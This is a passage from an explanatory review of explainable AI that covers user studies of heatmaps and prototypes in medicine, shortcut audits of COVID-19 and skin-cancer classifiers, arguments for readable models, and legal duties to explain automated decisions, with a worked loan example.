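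In one task, participants saw a single answer with its explanation and said whether they thought the answer was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the answer they thought was right. The researchers hid the class names so that participants could not use their own knowledge. The table shows the results for photographs of birds.

| Explanation | Believed the network when it was right | Believed it when it was wrong | Picked the right answer from four when the network was right | Picked it when the network was wrong |
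|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

Grad-CAM heatmaps helped participants identify which answer the network had chosen, but were almost no help in judging whether that answer was correct. Participants believed wrong answers almost as often as right ones. When the network was wrong, they identified its answer 53.6% of the time, but picked the right answer only about as often as they would have by guessing (25%).

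Kim and colleagues attribute the high rates of belief to confirmation bias, but they had no group that saw answers without explanations. They argue that such a group would have had no relevant information, because the class names were hidden. That is a good reason to compare the four-way choice with random guessing. In the first task, however, the missing group would have shown how often people accept a network's answer by default. Without it, the study can't show that the explanations made people more trusting.

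Critics also question whether the test was fair to prototypes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the test hid the similarity scores the network uses and asked participants for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. Colin and colleagues object that the researchers made comparisons between methods unfair by simplifying the more complex explanations. If anything, the simplification should have made prototypes easier to use. The study also found no sign that participants' similarity ratings for pairs of patches agreed with the scores of either prototype network, which is a problem for any explanation of the form "this looks like that".

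Participants rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after they saw their scores. They still valued explanations highly. On average, they said they would prefer a network without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk task and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one.

### Heatmaps that pointed at the bones

Clinicians know more about X-rays than crowd workers know about birds, so they might make better use of a heatmap. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested heatmaps with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the participants saw only an AI model's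 ratings of how likely each diagnosis was, and the other half also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays.

Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that participants' accuracy was about 73% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with a reasonably accurate model and by 4.4 points when the model came with heatmaps.

The researchers also built biased models, one of which rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but seeing them did not help clinicians regain the lost accuracy.

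These heatmaps may well have been faithful. To benefit from one, a clinician had to notice that it marked bone instead of lung, work out that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was guessing from age. The heatmap helped only with the first step. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed classifiers had similar trouble noticing shortcuts.

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports the same problem outside medicine. In its experiments on choosing job candidates, explanations did not make up for the harm done by wrong advice. Explanations may have helped in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, which covers recognising genetic syndromes from faces. Wrong predictions lowered participants' confidence by 0.154 with explanations and by 0.056 without them, but the uncertainty was too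 large to be sure of a difference.

### More persuasive when right and when wrong

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of right and wrong advice separately. They asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs, with help from an AI that was always right on ten of them and wrong on two. One group saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. The others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how many percentage points the AI's help added to accuracy.

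| What participants saw | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. This would happen if explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge whether it was right. The written explanation did best overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. A language model wrote that explanation to justify the prediction, so it may not have described anything the classifier computed.

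The study also included 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task of naming a skin disease. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI added 21.5 points. The gain was largest with the prediction alone and 8.1 points smaller with the written explanation. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best without explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.268).

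Wrong advice hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. A simpler explanation is that their accuracy was only 11.5% to begin with, so it could not fall much. Medical students did rely more on the AI in the same task, so expertise probably matters too.

### When doctors ignore good advice

Underreliance can do more harm than overreliance, though it gets less attention. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial published in The Lancet Digital Health in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant read the scans without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right on 80% of scans.

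Correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a right diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI. A reader who is right on 70% of scans without help would be right on about 81% with this advice. The increase includes the benefit of the prediction itself, so it overstates what the annotations added. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) appear to describe the same experiment in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. They report that annotated advice reduced underreliance and helped most with the harder cases of bleeding.

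Both accounts report that rejecting correct advice did more damage than following wrong advice. Part of the reason may be that an accurate AI gives people more chances to reject correct advice. Suppose a reader rejects 15% of correct advice and follows 40% of wrong advice. If the AI is right on 40 of 50 scans, she makes, on average, six mistakes by rejecting correct advice and four by following wrong advice. If it is right on only 30, the averages are 4.5 and 8.

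The finding has some support from other specialties. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) covers more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans and heart recordings. AI advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points on average, and underreliance was again more common and more damaging than overreliance. An explanation can therefore improve diagnoses just by making people follow an accurate AI more often, but it also leads to more harm when the AI is wrong.

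### Named features and prototypes in the clinic

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues tested explanations that name the characteristics a network detected and mark where they are. The network had learned to detect characteristics that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma, such as radial lines at the edge of a mole.

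Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the network's prediction alone, then the same images with explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. On 16 images, that is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The explanations always came second, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the images again.

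An earlier study of the same approach, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), involved 116 clinicians. The explanations raised their confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, but their diagnoses were no more accurate than with AI support that gave no explanations.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested explanations based on prototypes, which are similar parts of training images. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with a network's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw the prototypes. The last improvement was not significant. The network's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its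 estimates.

The averages conceal large differences between clinicians, some of whom did worse with explanations than without. Confidence rose slightly, while trust did not change significantly and if anything fell. Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, so people's opinions can have some value as evidence. But they gave these opinions afterwards, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as years of experience, predicted who would benefit.

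Nicolson and colleagues also measured whether clinicians relied on the network at the right times. They counted a decision as appropriate if the clinician used the network's estimate when it was better than her own, or disregarded it when it was worse. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions only from 65.8% to 69.2%, which could easily be chance with ten participants.

None of these trials let doctors correct a named feature, as a concept bottleneck would.

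### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they use different comparison groups. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The prediction and heatmap together improved accuracy by 6 points over no AI, but the heatmap added only 0.8 points to the prediction alone, which was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

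Explanations add little when people already do the task well. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that annotated advice helped physicians who were not radiologists, while the radiologists were already accurate on most cases. People have more to gain when the task is hard, but they may be unable to check the explanation.

For an explanation to help, checking an output with it has to be easier than doing the task from scratch. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues where explanations reduced overreliance when they were simpler than the task, but not when they were as complex as the task. This fits several of the results above. A radiologist who sees an annotation on a brain scan can check that spot for blood. A lay person who reads that a mole has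 an irregular border still has to judge the border, which is much of the original task. The heatmaps of low bone density were easy to see but hard to connect with a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia.

The AI's error rate can also affect whether explanations appear to help. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the AI's advice was always correct, so the study could not detect overreliance, and anything that made people follow the advice more often would have looked helpful.

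In Xu and colleagues' results for lay people, written explanations added 4.8 points compared with the prediction alone when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. In practice, people would probably start to distrust an AI that was wrong that often, if they found out.

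Telling people about those errors may help more than explaining individual answers. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance in a study of 272 participants. Showing participants how the AI had done on similar past cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong, but stating its overall accuracy did not. Participants did not report understanding the system any better, so the improvement would not have shown up in a questionnaire about understanding.

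## What high-stakes decisions require of an explanation

An explanation can make doctors more accurate on average and still be no use to the one patient whose scan the network misread. People who lose a loan or a parole hearing also want to know why, so that they can point out a mistake. A common argument holds that post-hoc explanations can't give them what they need:

1. A person whom a decision seriously affects has a right to reasons they can contest.
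2. Those reasons must be the ones that produced the output.
3. Post-hoc explanations do not guarantee this.
4. So post-hoc explanations are not enough.

An inaccurate explanation can keep a person from correcting the error behind a decision. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its records wrongly show a missed payment, but tells the applicant that her income is too low. She sends in her payslips, and the bank refuses her again because the false record is still there.

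Plenty of evidence supports the third premise. For example, some heatmaps barely change when someone scrambles the network's weights. The first premise is less secure in medicine, where many patients would choose a more accurate diagnosis over a better-explained one. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because a method with no general guarantees may still give an explanation that someone has tested on the case at hand, and because the argument leaves open what should replace post-hoc explanations.

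### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. She points out that an explanation agreeing with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which ones.

Even an explanation that agrees perfectly with a model's predictions can give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin describes a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model could use race to reproduce many of the predictions, and the resulting explanation would be that a defendant is high-risk because he is black. He would then contest a reason the first model never used, while an error in his criminal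 record went unnoticed.

Her main example of an alternative is a list of rules that predicts arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of people misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

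With *λ* = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rule list had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use for bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>, or about 73%, of COMPAS forms contain at least one error. The rule list uses only two or three facts about a defendant, who can check them himself.

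COMPAS is weaker evidence about deep networks than it may seem. Rudin notes that it is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and that its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. Disclosure would solve that problem without a new model. Readable rules can also be objectionable, and being able to read them lets people raise an objection but doesn't answer it. For example, a 19-year-old man can see exactly why the list counts him as a risk, and may well reply that nobody should lose their liberty for being young and male.

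Rudin's claim that readable models lose little accuracy is best supported for tables with meaningful columns, and it is less clear whether such models are good enough for images and text. Concept bottlenecks matched a standard network on knee X-rays but not on bird photos. Leakage can also make a network look more readable than it is.

Rudin suggests two rules for regulators. One would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The other, weaker rule would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule is easier to adopt because it doesn't prejudge which model to use, but a company that profits from secrecy has little reason to build a strong readable competitor to its own product.

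In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Rudner and Toner (2021) similarly advised that the best option for the time being might be to use simpler models whenever possible. They judged that existing explanation methods gave only one perspective on a system, made mistakes, needed human supervision and worked in few areas. Newer tools such as sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs have reduced these limitations but not removed them. The 2021 advice still looks right where a simple model can do the job, but it is less useful for reading scans or free text, where simple models have struggled.

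### The case for testing models instead

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), they argued that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but not judge a single case. A doctor often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible, so she falls back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues would therefore rely on thorough validation, much as doctors already prescribe some drugs that work for unknown reasons. Validation means measuring a model's accuracy on new patients, including patients from other hospitals.

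The experiments with clinicians fit this view, since heatmaps highlighting irrelevant bone did not protect the clinicians from a biased model. Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images. If a heatmap marks a kidney, nobody knows whether the network responded to the kidney or to something else in that area. But a doctor can consider whether a patient's glucose and body mass index make sense when an explanation based on health records highlights them. This reply is only partly convincing, because a network may use a variable in a way the doctor doesn't expect, such as using age only to correct a blood pressure reading.

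Their stronger reply is that hospitals can both validate a model and examine its reasons. Examining the reasons may expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. Trials have weaknesses too, since their patients are often unrepresentative and their results go out of date.

Validation also produces only averages. A 95% accuracy rate doesn't show which patients the network got wrong, and it gives those patients nothing to dispute. This matters even more outside medicine. For example, a risk score's overall accuracy doesn't help a prisoner whose file contains someone else's conviction.

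Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, compares post-hoc explanation, reliance on proven accuracy and readable models for medicine, and finds readable models the most promising. Boris Babic and colleagues doubt that explanations do much for healthcare, but Pearson, a journalist who covered their 2021 article for HealthExec, quotes them as accepting a less accurate readable model in some contexts as "the price we pay for procedural fairness". This suggests that proven accuracy can be most of what is needed when everyone involved wants the same thing, such as a correct diagnosis, but that accuracy alone is a poor substitute for reasons when an institution refuses someone a benefit or their freedom.

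### COVID-19 and the letter on the X-ray

Medical audits test both positions, because they show what explanations can reveal that validation misses. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a type of network that many research groups had reported could detect COVID-19 accurately. Those groups typically took their positive and negative X-rays from different places. DeGrave and colleagues did the same, using 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single US institution. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease.

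The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. To find out why, the researchers made heatmaps. These sometimes marked the lungs but often marked the letter that radiographers place on an X-ray to show left or right. The style of this letter differed between the sources. The researchers also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also changed the letters and the edges of the image.

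They then tested the letters directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold, and the positive image's fell to about 1/280 of their original value. Of 1,000 swaps of random same-size patches, four raised the negative image's odds more than the letter swap did, and none lowered the positive image's odds more. This is strong evidence for these two images, and much better than a heatmap alone.

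Testing at a new hospital had revealed the problem, which supports Ghassemi and colleagues. But DeGrave and colleagues found that such a test can miss shortcuts. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a classifier could use it and pass the test. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. That is plausible, but they showed only that such shortcuts were available in the new images, and did not measure how much the COVID-19 classifiers used them.

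### Five skin-cancer classifiers

Heatmaps show a local feature, such as a letter in a corner, better than one that covers the whole image, such as a colour. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses generated images to audit five classifiers, two of them smartphone apps, that separate melanoma from harmless look-alikes.

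For each classifier, generators produced two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. The generators were trained to change only things that affected the classifier's output. Two dermatologists then compared thousands of these pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair came from, and wrote down every difference they saw.

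The most common difference was darker pigment in the mole, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or a blue-white veil, both recognised signs of melanoma. But the dermatologists also noted differences in the surrounding skin, including its texture, hair and pinkness, few of which are established diagnostic signs.

The researchers checked the finding about pinkness by shifting the colour of all 20,260 images in one dataset. Making the images pinker moved scores towards benign for one classifier, DeepDerm, and towards malignant for Scanoma, one of the apps. Lighting or a camera setting could cause a similar colour shift, so a user might get a different result in another room.

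DeGrave and colleagues could confirm only colour this way, because no tool could reliably add or remove something like a pigment network without changing anything else. They also could not separate skin tone from lighting. The "malignant" versions often had darker skin around the mole, which might mean that the classifiers would rate darker-skinned patients as higher risk, or that they responded to shadows and exposure. The researchers consider both possibilities worrying. The method also depends on dermatologists noticing and describing a difference, so it could miss a pattern that people have no words for.

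Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more dangerous, but other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with experts did not indicate accuracy.

### Heatmaps against radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested the explanations that hospitals are most likely to see. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lung, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to measure how well radiologists agree. The researchers then compared heatmaps from seven methods with the first set of outlines. They scored only findings that the network had correctly detected, so its misses did not lower the heatmaps' scores.

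Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but on average its overlap with the outlines was 27% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its brightest point fell inside the outline 29% less often. For lung lesions, which are often small, its overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists', but for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56% higher.

The network detected medical devices such as tubes very well, with an AUROC of 0.97 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but the brightest point of the heatmap was on the device only 36% of the time. The network may have recognised these patients by something other than the device, or the heatmap may have been wrong. Saporta and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their comparison, so it measures how well heatmaps match expert judgement but not how faithful they are to the network. Pranav Rajpurkar,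 who led the work, says in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* that heatmaps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

The two audits by DeGrave and colleagues were more informative because the researchers changed an image and reran the classifier. But they studied models over many images and did not give any patient a reason for her own diagnosis that she could contest.

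### Three legal duties to explain

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, even when a human makes the final choice.

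The listed systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). A network that analyzes X-rays normally counts as high-risk through the separate rules for medical devices, so Article 86 would not cover a diagnosis based on its output.

It is slightly unclear when the right takes effect. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the general application date remained 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the listed systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rule that defines which systems are high-risk, so a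 bank could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

An older right comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. Rudin complained in 2018 that the law left unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate or faithful. The EU Court of Justice partly answered this in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, because few people could understand it, but it might be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. If a company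 wants to protect a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give the specific main reasons for refusing credit. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, but need not explain why a factor counted against the applicant. For scoring systems, the commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average and reporting the largest shortfalls.

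### One refused loan

A small invented network shows how an explanation based on intermediate features would fare under these rules. It has two hidden features, which its developers call "affluence" and "burden":

affluence = ReLU(1 + 0.8 × income + 0.6 × postcode score)

burden = ReLU(1 + 0.5 × debts)

The inputs are measured in standard deviations above or below the average applicant. The bank approves a loan if affluence minus burden is at least 0, a threshold the average applicant just meets.

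| Input | Applicant's value | Effect on score compared with an average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Postcode score | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Debts | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Total | | −0.5 |

The bank refuses her. Her affluence is 0.8, which is 0.2 below average, and her burden is 1.3, which is 0.3 above average. A feature-level explanation would therefore give burden, meaning her debts, as the main reason. But her postcode lowered the score twice as much as her debts did. The explanation hides this because her good income raised affluence, the same feature that her postcode lowered.

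| Duty | What the applicant should learn | What the two features contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | How the bank used the score, and the main elements of its decision | Possible elements, but nothing about the bank's procedure |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | How the system used her data to reach this result, in terms she can follow | How income and postcode combine |
| Regulation B | Postcode first, then debts | The wrong main reason, unless someone traces it back to the inputs |

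The bank could do better without looking at the features. It could run the network again with different inputs and tell her that she would have got the loan with an average postcode score, or with debts one standard deviation lower. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and it is certain to be true of the network because the bank has checked it.

Rudin objects that counterfactuals are not enough for high-stakes decisions. The smallest change to the input may not be the easiest one for a particular person, and counterfactuals leave out facts that aren't in the database. This applicant can pay off a debt, but she may not be able to move house. She also doesn't learn whether the bank should be using postcodes.

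The features could be more useful to a regulator. The "affluence" formula shows that the network treats a postcode as a substitute for income, which could disadvantage an ethnic group concentrated in certain areas. However, the features that real networks learn from tables with dozens of columns seldom have names that fit this well.

### Proving that a feature played no part

A regulator who suspects discrimination wants to know that the network did not use ethnicity, directly or through a proxy. Showing that a network has no harmful feature is much harder than finding one, which is already difficult. If ethnicity is missing from a list of features, the network may ignore it, or the feature may lie in the part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder leaves out.

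One approach is to look for shortcuts in the training data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. If a detector for image sharpness can tell positive from negative X-rays in a COVID-19 dataset, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals assembled. Those three datasets may still contain shortcuts for which no one has built a detector.

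Another approach is to estimate how much of a network's performance known signals explain. Networks can infer demographic attributes such as sex from medical images, often using signals that doctors don't notice. The DREAM study, listed in Stanford's *All Publications*, identified some of these signals and estimated that they accounted for about 15% of the networks' performance in radiology and 42% in dermatology, which leaves most of it unexplained.

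Researchers can also delete a concept from the activations. LEACE, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes a layer's activations so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen concept from them. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so later layers, which are nonlinear, may still recover the concept.

Testing a model's behaviour can put an upper limit on how often an input affects its decisions. If a bank changes the postcode in 3,000 randomly chosen applications and no decision changes, it can be 95% confident that changing the postcode would alter fewer than about 0.1% of decisions in similar cases. The test does not measure the effect of other columns that carry the same information, such as the applicant's school or employer.

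### Reasons for one case, and how certain they are

The colour experiment showed that making an image pinker generally raises Scanoma's melanoma score, but not that pinkness affected a particular patient's result, since her mole may have had other suspicious features. Testing that requires editing her own photograph and running the classifier again, as DeGrave and colleagues did for a few individual errors. In one case, where Scanoma had wrongly reported a melanoma, their generator made the grooves in the surrounding skin more prominent and also changed the mole's colour. The two changes together altered the answer, but the test doesn't show whether either was necessary.

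The experiment on a language model's preeclampsia features is probably the closest anyone has come to a tested explanation of a single output from a large network, but it took experts a lot of work.

A doctor or judge would also need to know how far to trust the explanation. Cinà and colleagues point to work on the uncertainty of Shapley values, which divide an output among its inputs by averaging each input's effect over all possible orders of adding the inputs. α-TCAV does something similar for concept vectors. Most such methods measure how much an explanation would vary with another sample or another run.

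A stable explanation can still be wrong. If a method estimated the postcode's effect on the refused applicant as −0.30 in every run, give or take 0.02, it would look precise even if the true effect were −0.60. To put accurate error bars on an explanation, researchers need to know how often the method is wrong on similar cases. So far they know this mainly for artificial data and planted faults.

### Updated models and mixed inputs

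Appeals can take months, and a company may retrain its model in that time. If the bank's next version gave postcodes half the weight, the same applicant's score would rise from −0.5 to −0.2. The bank would still refuse her, but her postcode and debts would now count equally against her, so the reasons in the original letter would be out of date.

The most practical remedy is to keep records. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* defines accountability as the ability to trace every decision to a specific version of the model. A bank that keeps each version and the applicant's data can reproduce the decision and test any explanation of it. EU law offers only partial protection. Under the transitional rules that Cuatrecasas describes, a high-risk system already on the market before the new rules apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Retraining could alter a network's features without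 counting as a significant design change.

Records don't show whether an explanation of the old version of a network still holds for the new one. Training a new sparse autoencoder won't settle this, because two autoencoders can learn different dictionaries of features even from the same network. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic proposed crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models and show which features the models share. Later work found that the training penalty could make a shared feature look as if it belonged to only one model.

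Outputs that depend on both an image and a text raise a further problem. Suppose a model reads an X-ray together with a referral note and gives these logits for pneumonia:

| What the model receives | Logit |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| X-ray only | 1 |
| Note only | 1 |
| X-ray and note | 4 |

Removing the X-ray lowers the logit by 3, and so does removing the note. These effects add up to 6, but the logit is only 4. Shapley values would give each input 2, which adds up to the right total but doesn't show that half of the logit comes from the combination. Perhaps the note mentions a fever, which leads the model to read a faint shadow as an infection. A heatmap beside a list of important words would not show that connection.

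Attribution graphs for vision-language models are meant to trace such connections, but they still depend on human experts. Until someone can trace them reliably for a single patient, the model's developers can at least report all four logits. A patient whose note contains a mistake would then know that the model's answer depends heavily on the note, because the logit would fall from 4 to 1 without it.
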